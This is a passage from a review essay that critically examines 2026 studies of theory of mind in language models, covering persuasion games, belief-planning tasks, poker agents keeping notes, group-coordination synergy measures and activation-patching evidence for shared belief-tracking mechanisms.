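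The researchers preregistered seven hypotheses about OpenAI's o1-preview and 124 people. When the researchers revealed the target's mental state, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the researchers hid it, people won 29%, and o1-preview's win rate was not significantly above the 10% that the researchers allowed for chance (*p* = 0.133). The paper's figures for o1-preview's win rate in the hidden condition are inconsistent, implying anything from 10% to 20%.

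The model failed mostly because it didn't ask. People asked about everything relevant in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%. When the researchers made each turn an explicit choice between asking and disclosing, o1-preview won 80% of 20 hidden games, so it could use the answers once it had them. Moore and colleagues reasonably argue that knowing to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, but a habit of answering at once, learned in training, would produce the same behavior.

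A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's later model o3 and added human targets. Some of these people acted on values the researchers had assigned them, and others acted on their own values.

| Games won | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed target | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
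| Human target, assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Human target, own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 had the same weakness as o1-preview, and the pattern remained significant after a Holm correction. Yet o3 persuaded human targets at least as well as people did, though it asked them very little. In the hidden games with assigned values, it asked about the target's knowledge or values an average of 0.4 times per game. What it told people in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. The human targets often volunteered what they wanted, and some may have chosen the persuader's proposal when doing so left them no worse off.

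The figures for human targets are less reliable than those for the program. The researchers had to drop 182 of 413 games with assigned values because the target's first choice didn't fit those values, and the 94% comes from only 18 games. Still, the comparison shows that success at persuasion is weak evidence of theory of mind, because a fluent speaker with plenty of arguments can win people over without finding out what they think.

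### Producing a belief without talking

An agent can also change what people believe by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) turns ExploreToM, which generates stories and tracks every character's beliefs, into a planning task. The model has to create situations like the one in the Sally-Anne story. It receives goals, such as "Liam believes the clock is in the cupboard, but it is in the drawer", and has to achieve them by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs.

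The researchers set 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding, for 600 tasks in all. For each task they also wrote a story in which the goals come true, and asked the model questions about it. The table gives the results for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| | Answered every question correctly | Achieved every goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
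| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

Three of these models were much better at answering than at acting. GPT-5 was about equally good at both and was the only model to do better than people. The comparison with people is approximate, because the 40 participants had each passed two screening tasks and used a drag-and-drop display, while the models used text commands. People's scores varied less between settings than GPT-5's did.

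Whether GPT-5 answered a task's questions correctly hardly predicted whether it would achieve the task's goals. It achieved them in 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and in 73% of the others. One reason may be that the model chooses the story when it plans, so it can succeed with a simple plot even if it loses track of complicated ones. Unlike real colleagues, the characters also go wherever the model sends them.

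### Coordinating with a partner

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether models can work together when they know different things. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used Schelling points, choices people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to pick them. Two models each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word. For a chef and a surgeon, the words might be "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time".

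The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know each other's profession, they should choose the shared word, "knife".
- If only the chef knows the other's profession, the chef should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cooking.
- If neither knows, they should choose the neutral word, "time".

Both players always know which of these situations they are in. Each of 14 models played 90 games, covering ten scenarios under the three conditions with three prompts. Players who chose at random would agree on the intended word in one game out of 16, or about 6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to 100% in the first two conditions. Most of the others, which had 31 billion parameters or fewer, succeeded in 20–30% of games when only one player knew. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to reflect on what its partner knew.

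The last condition may be a poor test, because a chef who sees "scalpel" on the list could guess that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "knife". Gemini 3.1 Pro also generated the scenarios, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) put two to four agents in a simulated house, where each agent knows different facts, can't enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. In one task, an agent knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 but spends 15 turns on its own jobs before passing this on. By then, a partner has guessed wrong and the frame is in cabinet 40. In 37 of the 40 failures that the researchers examined, agents similarly failed to take account of what their partners knew or could do. The researchers had already discarded any task that agents couldn't complete when they all had full information,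 so trouble operating in the simulated house is unlikely to explain most failures.

On the hard set of tasks, none of seven models completed a single task in all three attempts, although they answered 45.0% of questions about each other's knowledge correctly. Three successes in a row would be rare anyway, because single attempts succeeded only 3–8% of the time. Even at 8%, the chance of three independent successes is about one in 2,000. Each set also probably had only about 40 scored tasks, since all the overall success rates across three attempts are multiples of 2.5%.

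The gap between answering and acting also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks:

| Average over single attempts | Standard set: acting | Standard set: answering | Hard set: acting | Hard set: answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

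On the standard set, the two Gemini models were better at acting than at answering. A language model generated both sets from examples. Current models had failed to act correctly on 90% of the example tasks for the hard set and 80% of those for the standard set. Selecting for failures of action tends to produce a gap between acting and answering even if the two are equally difficult in general. The hard set is useful for finding out how agents fail, but a fair estimate of the gap would need tasks not selected for either kind of failure.

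## Can theory of mind emerge from agents interacting?

Some researchers claim that theory of mind can be "emergent", meaning that agents acquire it by interacting with one another, whatever the size of the model. Lin and Hou (2026) make this claim about poker-playing agents in *Readable Minds*. In their study, every session in which the agents could keep notes scored higher for theory of mind than any session in which they could not.

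### Poker with and without a notebook

In Texas Hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in stages, with betting in between. A player with weak cards can still win by betting until the others give up (fold). Lin and Hou had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, play sessions of up to 100 hands.

The experiment varied whether agents could read and write a file of notes between hands and whether they received poker advice, such as which starting cards to play. Agents without notes had instructions not to create or open any file. Each of the four combinations had five sessions, for 20 in all.

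Claude Sonnet 4 also coded the notes on a six-level scale:

| Level | What the notes contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about opponents | |
| 1 | Frequencies | "folds 30%" |
| 2 | Traits | "aggressive player" |
| 3 | Conditional predictions | If he checks after betting earlier, he is probably weak |
| 4 | A plan based on the opponent's habits | "raise wide because he folds to aggression" |
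| 5 | The opponent's view of the agent | "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through" |

The coding was conservative, so notes that fell between two levels got the lower one. Lin and Hou also counted bluffs that an agent made because it expected a particular opponent to fold, and checked how often the agents' opening moves followed a simple chart of cautious play.

| | Average maximum level | Hands with an opponent-based bluff | Opening moves that followed the chart |
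|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | 3.0 | 18.2% | 67% |
| Notes only | 2.8 | 11.6% | 68% |
| Advice only | 0 | 0% | 79% |
| Neither | 0 | 0% | 78% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour like theory of mind, and that poker advice only refines it. They also report that agents frequently reached Level 5, and that individual agents averaged 3.3 with advice and 3.5 without. The "maximum" of 3.0 therefore can't be the highest level that any agent reached.

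### The smallest p-value five sessions allow

For their main result, Lin and Hou compared five sessions with notes to five without and got a two-sided p-value of 0.008. If the notes file had no effect, all 252 ways of splitting the ten scores into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only two of those splits put the five highest scores in one group and the five lowest in the other, as in the observed result, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079.

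With five sessions in each group, this test cannot give a smaller two-sided p-value, however large the difference. *permApprox* (2026), a paper on such tests, describes the possible p-values as a coarse grid when few rearrangements exist. The p-value can never be zero, because the arrangement that actually occurred is always counted.

| Sessions per group | Ways to split them | Smallest two-sided p-value |
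|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0079 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

No result from this comparison could therefore have met a threshold of 0.005, though one more session per group would have made that possible.

However, the study's evidence against chance is stronger than the p-value of 0.008 suggests. Advice made little difference to the levels, so Lin and Hou could have compared all ten sessions with notes to all ten without. The levels in those groups don't overlap either, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001 and means that luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

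### Could the zeros have been anything else?

The coders assigned levels by reading the agents' memory files. Lin and Hou had told the memoryless agents not to write any files, and checked afterwards that they had not. An agent without memory would therefore have scored zero however well it understood its opponents.

The number of coded files supports this reading. The coder assessed 2,950 snapshots of memory files, close to the 3,000 or so that the ten sessions with notes would produce at one snapshot per agent per hand. The sessions without notes therefore seem to have contributed none.

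An agent without memory was certain to score zero whether or not it modelled its opponents, so its score is not evidence about whether it did. The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the two groups' scores differ by luck, but they differ because only agents with memory could score above zero. More sessions would lower the p-value without fixing this problem.

The zeros for opponent-based bluffs may have the same cause. A bluff counts only if it is based on the agent's model of its opponent, and in the paper's example that model comes from the notes. An agent wrote that an opponent, Doyle, folds to aggression at a certain stage, and later made him fold by raising three times with weak cards. If the coder needed a note like this to classify a bluff as opponent-based, agents without notes could only have scored zero.

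Lin and Hou anticipate this objection. They say the memoryless agents received equivalent information about the game in their context window (the text a model can draw on at any moment) but formed no opponent models. The files can't show that the memoryless agents formed none. The reply also weakens the claim about memory. If the context window held earlier hands, both groups could remember them, and the experiment varied only whether agents could write notes.

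### Was the modelling unprompted?

According to the abstract, the behaviour emerged "without explicit training or prompting". But the methods section states that the agents that got no poker advice were told "to play poker and track opponents". An agent with a notes file and an instruction to track opponents will naturally write notes about them. These notes are good evidence that Claude follows instructions, but they are not evidence that interaction produced a new ability.

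Lin and Hou don't list this instruction for the agents that did get advice, so the claim may be fairer for those agents. But Lin and Hou acknowledge that Claude's training data probably include poker strategy. Poker books and forums often describe players as aggressive or too quick to fold, so a model can write convincing notes by imitating those descriptions.

The rise from lower to higher levels over a session is also weak evidence of learning. Each snapshot's level is the highest the agent reached for any opponent. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of writing a Level 3 remark on every hand, and remarks stay in the file. The chance that the file contains at least one is then 52% after seven hands and 79% after fifteen, even though the agent has not become any better at understanding people.

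### Are the notes about minds, and are they accurate?

Most of the scale does not require an agent to attribute beliefs to anyone. "Folds 30%" is a frequency, and a rule can link a player's checking to the cards he holds without mentioning what he believes. Povinelli and Vonk's objection to the chimpanzee experiments applies here too, because an agent could reach Level 4 by learning rules about behaviour. Only Level 5 clearly involves a belief, which is what the opponent thinks of the agent.

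A second model, GPT-4o, recoded 127 snapshots. It gave the same level as Claude for 79.5% of them and never differed by more than one level. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A program that only searched for keywords scored 0.44. These checks are reasonable evidence that the levels describe the text consistently, but they can't show that the text describes the opponents correctly or that the agent used it.

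Lin and Hou tested accuracy separately by checking, for each of 56 labels, whether the opponent differed from the rest of the table in the direction the label implied. The opponent did in 31 cases, or 55.4% (*p* = 0.50), which is about what guessing would achieve. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 68%, so the agents may still have had modest skill that this test was too small to detect.

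The result was better for the strength of the labels. Agents wrote more emphatic descriptions of opponents whose play was further from the table's average (a correlation of 0.36, *p* = 0.005). The agents may therefore have noticed which opponents played unusually without reliably noticing how their play differed. The differences may also have been small, because all three players were copies of the same model.

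Lin and Hou also tested whether agents played differently after writing a label. Across 43 pairs of agent and opponent, play changed about twice as much around the first label as it did for memoryless agents around an arbitrary point (0.51 against 0.27 on their index), though a significance test on the shifts gave *p* = 0.26. The timing of the labels could explain the difference. First labels usually appeared within seven hands, and rates based on so few hands are noisy. If a player raises 25% of the time, their measured rate typically varies by 16 percentage points over seven hands and by six points over fifty.

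*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players* found that language models' actions in the game often don't match their written reasoning. A shrewd note about an opponent is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses what it wrote.

### Pooled hands and uncorrected tests

Some of the smallest p-values come from treating every hand as independent. The agents with advice made opponent-based bluffs in 18.2% of hands, compared with 11.6% for those with only notes. With about 500 hands in each condition, this difference gives the reported p-value of 0.004. But hands from one session share the same three agents and growing notes. By the formula for grouped questions, a correlation of only 0.02 between hands in a session would nearly triple the variance and raise the p-value to about 0.09.

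Lin and Hou acknowledge that hands are not fully independent, but answer that their conclusion holds regardless because no session without notes contained any opponent-based bluffs. This is fair for the comparison with memoryless agents, although those agents may have been unable to score at all. It doesn't help with the comparison between agents with and without advice.

Lin and Hou also did not correct for running several tests. All seven of the significant results among the paper's eleven p-values would remain significant after a Holm correction at 0.05. But none would if the comparisons of pooled hands were replaced with comparisons of five sessions against five, because the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05/11, or about 0.0045, and five against five cannot produce one that low. Lin and Hou say they specified their analyses in advance, but they do not cite a public preregistration.

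### What survives

The difference in opening moves is the most solid result, because it comes from the game logs and every agent could have scored high or low. The notes condition changed how the agents played. Agents with notes followed the cautious chart 10 to 12 percentage points less often than agents without them, whether or not they had advice. Among agents with advice, each of the five sessions with notes had a lower rate than any of the five without.

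It is much less clear that the agents were exploiting their opponents' weaknesses. Lin and Hou call the departures from the chart deliberate exploitation, but they also say that the chart suits a full table and that good players enter many more hands in a three-player game. Departing from it could simply be better poker. Agents with notes also only played each other, so the study can't show that notes help an agent win. The gap between the richest and poorest player was larger with notes, but not significantly (*p* = 0.15). The average gap with notes and advice was 45,246 chips, which is puzzling because three players with 10,000 chips each have only 30,000 between them. A gap that large is possible only if players could get more chips.

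Lin and Hou list many of the study's limits: one family of models, no human players, few sessions, language models as coders, and identical opponents. They also point out that one group was told it could write and the other was told it could not. They suggest adding agents that reflect on their opponents but can't keep what they write. They have released the code and raw data, so others can reanalyse the games.

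This leaves the narrower finding that Claude agents with a notes file write increasingly elaborate descriptions of their opponents, even without poker advice, and play differently from agents with no file. It is still unclear whether they understand their opponents any better.

### A better poker experiment

The most useful change would be to give the agents opponents whose strategies the researchers know. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) did this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player always earns more in any single round by defecting, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. One model played 250 games against five programmed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the model's last move. Because the researchers knew the opponent's strategy,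 they could score the model's beliefs about its opponent separately from its play.

As in the rock-paper-scissors games, identifying the opponent's strategy and choosing the best move did not always go together. Against an opponent that chose at random, the model identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 87%. Defecting is the best reply to a random opponent, and the model also tended to defect when unsure.

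In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) also used fixed opponents, and a simplified poker game in which they knew every private card. Researchers could use both fixed opponents and known cards in a poker study, and measure every agent in the same way. After every ten hands, they could copy each agent, ask the copy to predict an opponent's next move, and then discard the copy so that the question doesn't affect the game.

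Varying the notes would help to isolate their effect. Some agents could keep their own notes, some could write notes that the researchers then erase, and some could receive accurate notes about a different opponent. If agents play just as well with notes about a different opponent as with their own, they aren't using the content of the notes.

To test for beliefs rather than habits, the researchers could use an opponent that calls more often once it has seen the agent bluff. The agent would make the same bluff in every game, but the opponent would see the agent's weak cards at the end of the hand in only some of them. An agent that tracks what its opponent knows should bluff less after its cards have been shown. The opponent would have to behave identically in both kinds of game until the next bluff, so that a rule based on the opponent's past behaviour could not produce the difference.

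In *Poker Arena*, Singla, Garg and Singh (2026) seated seven different models together, hid their names from one another, and had judges from other model families score how well each player read its opponents. They also tested whether notes from an earlier session helped. Over ten paired sessions, GPT-5.4 averaged 115 more chips with the notes, Kimi K2 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 43 fewer, but none of these differences was significant. This doesn't contradict Lin and Hou, since agents could take notes during each session either way, but it is a reason not to assume that more memory makes an agent better at dealing with others.

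### More than the sum of its parts?

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asks whether a group of agents has properties that its members don't have individually. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's choices, and they don't know the group's size. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

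A web summary of Riedl (2026) gives the example of a target of 55. If all ten agents choose 5, the total is 50, and if they all choose 6, it is 60. Identical agents will swing between the two totals forever, so to reach 55, some have to choose 5 and others 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions:

- *Plain.* The prompt explains the game and recommends choosing the midpoint of the remaining range.
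- *Persona.* Each agent also gets a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- *Theory of mind.* Each agent gets a character and an instruction to think through what the others might choose, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust its own choice to complement the group.

The main measure is synergy, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. One example is a staircase lamp with a switch at each end. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off, so the position of one switch alone gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it.

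For the guessing game, let *Vₜ* be how far the group's total is from the target in round *t*, and *Xₖ,ₜ* how far agent *k* is from an equal share of the target. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Synergy is then

*S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)*

The first term measures how well the group's current error predicts its next error. The second adds up how well each agent's choice predicts that next error. If the group's error provides 0.6 bits and each of the ten agents provides 0.03, then *S* = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If each agent provides 0.1 bits, *S* is −0.4. A negative *S* doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts the same information repeatedly if several agents' choices provide it.

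A positive value doesn't require agents to think about each other either. Suppose that all ten hear "too high" and lower their numbers. The group's error now predicts its next error quite well, while any single agent's choice may predict it poorly. Riedl therefore compares the real groups with shuffled data. If the results are laid out with one row per round and one column per agent, the two shuffles work like this:

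| Shuffle | What changes | What a higher score on the real data suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Row | Which agent made which choice within a round | Agents keep distinct roles over time |
| Column | When choices occurred | Choices fit together over time |

Riedl describes the column shuffle in two ways. The main text says it keeps each agent's pattern but breaks the alignment between agents, which would mean shifting each column separately. The appendix describes moving short blocks of rounds for all agents at once, so choices from the same round stay together. Beating the second version shows mainly that the order of rounds matters, as it would in any group that swings between too high and too low. Riedl also used a stricter baseline, a simulated group whose members all follow the midpoint strategy without coordinating.

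### One small model, several verdicts

Riedl's second measure of synergy is emergence capacity. For a pair of agents, it is the information about their next choices that their current choices provide together but neither provides alone. Riedl applied both measures to other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. He tested each measure both by combining the p-values of all the groups with Fisher's method and by checking, in each condition, whether scores tended to exceed those of shuffled data.

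| P-values for Llama 3.1 8B | All groups combined | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group error (*S*) | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.233 | 0.068 |
| Emergence capacity | below 0.001 | 0.252 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

So depending on the test, a researcher could report synergy in the plain groups, synergy in the persona groups, or no synergy. The groups were also bad at the game, solving it 11% of the time with the plain prompt, 14% with personas and 5.5% with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl reports all of these results, so readers can see that the tests conflict.

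The combined p-values need care. For GPT-4.1, about 3.5% of groups had a p-value for *S* below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 3.3% and the combined p-value was 1. GPT-4.1's result could arise if many groups lean slightly towards synergy, and Riedl's other test suggests that they do. But it could also come from a single p-value of zero, because Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so one zero makes the combined p-value zero. With the 200 shuffles Riedl used, the smallest valid p-value is 1/201. *Permutation p-values should never be zero (2016)* warns that many software packages return zeros, and that combining or correcting them is especially risky. Publishing the individual p-values would show whether any were zero.

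The results for the theory-of-mind prompt also depend on the method. In his web summary, Riedl says both measures of synergy are significantly elevated in this condition. In the paper, however, emergence capacity was significant in only 18% of these groups, compared with 37% of the plain groups and 44% of the persona groups. When Riedl sorted the agents' choices into three categories instead of two, the theory-of-mind groups showed no synergy after he removed simple time trends (*p* = 0.991), but did show it against the simulated midpoint players (*p* = 0.025). The plain and persona groups had the opposite pattern. Riedl considers the simulated players the better baseline, and he may be right, since they remove more of what agents do without coordinating. But the conclusion depends on the baseline, so his choice would have been much more convincing if he had publicly committed to it in advance.

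### Does telling agents to think about others give them theory of mind?

The theory-of-mind prompt had a clear effect on GPT-4.1. With this prompt, but not in the other two conditions, the choices of any three agents predicted the group's next error better than in shuffled data. More groups also contained agents with lasting differences. But the prompt had told the agents to consider each other's roles and complement the group, so their complementary differences are evidence that the instruction worked. We can't infer how it worked from the fact that the prompt is named after theory of mind.

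An agent could follow the instruction without modelling anyone. It might reason that others will probably round down, and so round up, regardless of who the others are or what has happened so far. Ten agents that happen to adopt different habits of this kind would look like a team with specialised roles. Some agents mention in their reasoning what others might choose, but none of them can see any other agent's choices.

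The prompt also didn't clearly help. GPT-4.1's success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Among the four other models, adding the instruction to personas raised the success rate slightly for one (59% to 61%) and lowered it for three, including Qwen3, which fell from 71% to 58%. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning about what the others might be doing. Riedl reduced the problem by telling the agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

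*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same game. In large groups that learned the size of their error, about 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. None of the language-model agents did this. Maini and colleagues also told agents in small groups to develop a consistent role that differed from the others'. These groups took longer in five of six comparisons, even though their agents were also told the group's total.

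They then trained a model to repeat its previous number, rewarding it only if it also gave a coherent reason. Versions that sometimes repeated their number often solved more games than versions that always changed it or almost never changed it. Agents can therefore work together better by changing their numbers less often, which requires no insight into anyone else. The people who kept their numbers may not have been using such insight either.

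Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition, since it also arises in very simple systems. To test for theory of mind in this game, a researcher could place one agent among nine programmed players that overreact to feedback in some groups and barely move in others. An agent that models its partners should learn to hold still in the first kind of group and make larger changes in the second, without being told to think about the other players.

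## Can looking inside a model settle the question?

An agent that holds still when its partners overreact may have a model of those partners, or it may have a habit that happens to suit the game. Better behavioural tests can rule out some explanations, but more than one procedure can always produce the same answers. A language model that passes the Sally-Anne test could have a mechanism dedicated to reasoning about other people's minds, but it could also have memorised how such stories end, or have a general way of tracking changes that works as well for objects as for people.

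Researchers can record every number an open-weight model computes, change some of them and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with a child or an ape. Such experiments give evidence about how a model gets its answers, not only about whether the answers match people's. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used these experiments to choose among the three explanations.

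### Changing one part at a time

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer adds to them. Each layer has small components called attention heads, which move information between words. At each word, a head gives a weight to every earlier word and brings forward information mainly from those with high weights. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two models in the study, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all.

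Activation patching tests what one of these parts does. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves a head's output. She then runs the model on a second prompt, replacing the same head's output with the saved one and leaving everything else alone. If the answer changes, that head's output affects it.

Suppose a food truck starts on Elm Avenue in the first story, and Bob moves it to Juniper Lane after Alice has gone. In the second story, it starts on Juniper Lane, and Bob moves it to Elm Avenue while Alice watches. Alice will look on Elm Avenue in both stories. If a head's output means "her belief is out of date", patching it from the first story into the second should push the model towards "Juniper Lane". That answer is wrong in both stories, so a head that only carried the words "Elm Avenue" could not have this effect.

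Sahin and colleagues measure the shift with a causal mediation score, which they adapted from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025):

*s = (f(c, p′) − f(t, p′)) − (f(c, p) − f(t, p))*

Here *p* is the second prompt, and *p′* is the same prompt with the head's output replaced. *t* is the correct answer to the second prompt ("Elm Avenue"), and *c* is the answer the hypothesis predicts after the patch ("Juniper Lane"). The logit *f(y, p)* is the score the model gives answer *y* on prompt *p* before converting it into a probability. If the logits for "Juniper Lane" and "Elm Avenue" are 12 and 18 before the patch and 14 and 17 after it, then *s* = (14 − 17) − (12 − 18) = 3. The odds of "Juniper Lane" against "Elm Avenue" have risen about twentyfold, although the model still gives "Elm Avenue" the higher score.

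### Beliefs, photographs and Python

The study used three tasks with the same structure:

| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees the truck and drives away, then Bob moves it | Alice sees Bob move the truck | Where would Alice go to find it? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture, then Bob moves the truck | Bob moves the truck, then the photographer takes a picture | Where does the photograph show it? |
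| Python code | *b = a.copy()*, then an item in *a* changes | *b = a*, then an item in *a* changes | What is that item in *b*? |

In Python, the first command makes a separate copy of list *a*, and the copy keeps the old value when *a* changes. The second only gives the same list another name, *b*, so *b* changes along with *a*. The belief and photograph tasks also had versions about a woman who dyes her hair and a library book that somebody reshelves.

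Some pairs of prompts differed only in divergence, meaning whether the belief, photograph or copy no longer matched the current state of things. Others differed only in the answer, or in both. For each kind of pair, the researchers averaged the scores of all 1,920 heads into a list they call a fingerprint.

In the belief task, the heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35, and those for the answer were in layers 36 to 46. The two fingerprints had a correlation of only 0.21. Their sum correlated at 0.98 with the fingerprint for pairs in which both divergence and the answer differed, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual fingerprints. So one group of heads seems to signal that a representation is out of date, and a later group fetches the answer. Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, showed the same two stages, with a correlation of 0.99 for the sum.

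The most important comparison is between tasks. These are the correlations for Qwen, with negative scores set to zero:

| | Divergence fingerprints | Answer fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Belief and code | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Photograph and code | 0.85 | 0.73 |

For divergence, the results for beliefs are more like those for Python than those for photographs, so similar wording can't explain the overlap. But most of the 1,920 heads have almost no effect. A few dozen strong ones largely determine each correlation, so a few weak heads specific to beliefs would barely change it.

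Qwen had more attention heads with a significant effect on divergence for beliefs (49) than for photographs (19), but Gemma had fewer (38 for beliefs and 47 for photographs). So these counts don't show an extra mechanism for beliefs either.

### Moving a belief with a photograph

Similar fingerprints show that the same heads matter in each task, but those heads might still carry different signals from task to task. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took 22 of Qwen's belief-divergence heads and, for each task, calculated the difference between their average outputs on out-of-date and up-to-date prompts. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs while the model worked on prompts from the same task or another one.

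On belief prompts, the belief signal moved the model towards the wrong location by 20.9 logits more than a random change of the same size did. The signal from photographs moved it by 23.2. Expressed as a percentage of the effect of each task's own signal, the results were:

| Prompts | Belief signal | Photograph signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
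| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

When the researchers gave each head another head's signal, the effect was less than one logit, so it matters which head gets which signal. The photograph signal did especially well given that the researchers tested the belief signal on the same prompts they had calculated it from, which gave the belief signal an advantage. However, on photograph prompts, the code signal had less than a quarter of the photograph signal's effect, so the three tasks share much of a signal but probably not all of it.

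The researchers also suspect that the divergence signal works as a pointer, directing the later heads to the answer without containing it. In false-belief stories, those heads normally gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one. Subtracting the false-belief signal just before those heads shifted most of this attention to the current location.

The effect on the answers was much weaker. Accuracy on false-belief stories fell only from 96.9% to 94.2%, and a random edit of the same size lowered it to 94.7%. Adding the signal to true-belief stories lowered accuracy more, from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random edit. These edits were four times the average difference between true-belief and false-belief stories, so they may have put the model in a state it never normally reaches. The researchers call the evidence for a pointer suggestive, which seems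 fair.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), a study of Llama-3-70B and two other models, provides clearer evidence for a pointer. In one of its stories, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee, and the right answer to the question is "coffee". In a second story, the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers patched the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as if they had transferred the drink itself. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. They had apparently transferred something closer to "the first one", which the model then used to find a drink in the story it was reading.

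### Does this count for or against theory of mind?

Sahin and colleagues' results are evidence against pure memorisation. A model that had only memorised how Sally-Anne stories end would probably not use the same heads for a Python list. They concede that the model could still be following a template, but the template would have to be abstract enough to cover beliefs, photographs and code.

The results also count against a dedicated mind-reading module, at least at the stage the researchers examined. They patched heads only at the last position in the prompt, where the model is about to answer. By then, other parts of the model may already have determined that Alice didn't see the truck move. This earlier step differs between tasks, since the photograph stories require the model to determine whether the photographer took the picture before the move, and the code requires it to tell a copy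 from a second name. An understanding that people don't know about things they haven't seen would be part of this earlier step. The researchers acknowledge that there may be further computation specific to beliefs.

Prakash and colleagues found a step of this kind. Some of their stories state whether one character can observe the other. When they patched the activations for that sentence in layers 10 to 23, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to what the character would have seen. Researchers could test whether this step is specific to minds by comparing it with the step that determines what a camera has recorded.

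An error at this earlier stage could also explain why models fail Ullman's altered stories. If a model treats a belief as out of date whenever someone has left the room, its later attention heads will retrieve the wrong answer even if they work correctly.

### False photographs in people

The photograph task comes from a 1990 study of children by Deborah Zaitchik. The children watched an instant camera take a picture of an object. Somebody moved the object while the picture developed, and the children had to say where it was in the photograph. As with the false-belief task, most three-year-olds fail and most four-year-olds pass, according to *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*. One would expect this if both tasks depend on a general ability to keep a past situation separate from the present one.

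But *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* reports that autistic children, and deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, reliably pass the photograph task while struggling with false beliefs.

Brain scans also suggest a difference. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, studied the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain on each side. In seven people they scanned in two experiments, the signal there rose by 1.6% for false-belief stories and 0.7% for false-photograph stories. People answered the belief questions slightly faster, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the larger rise.

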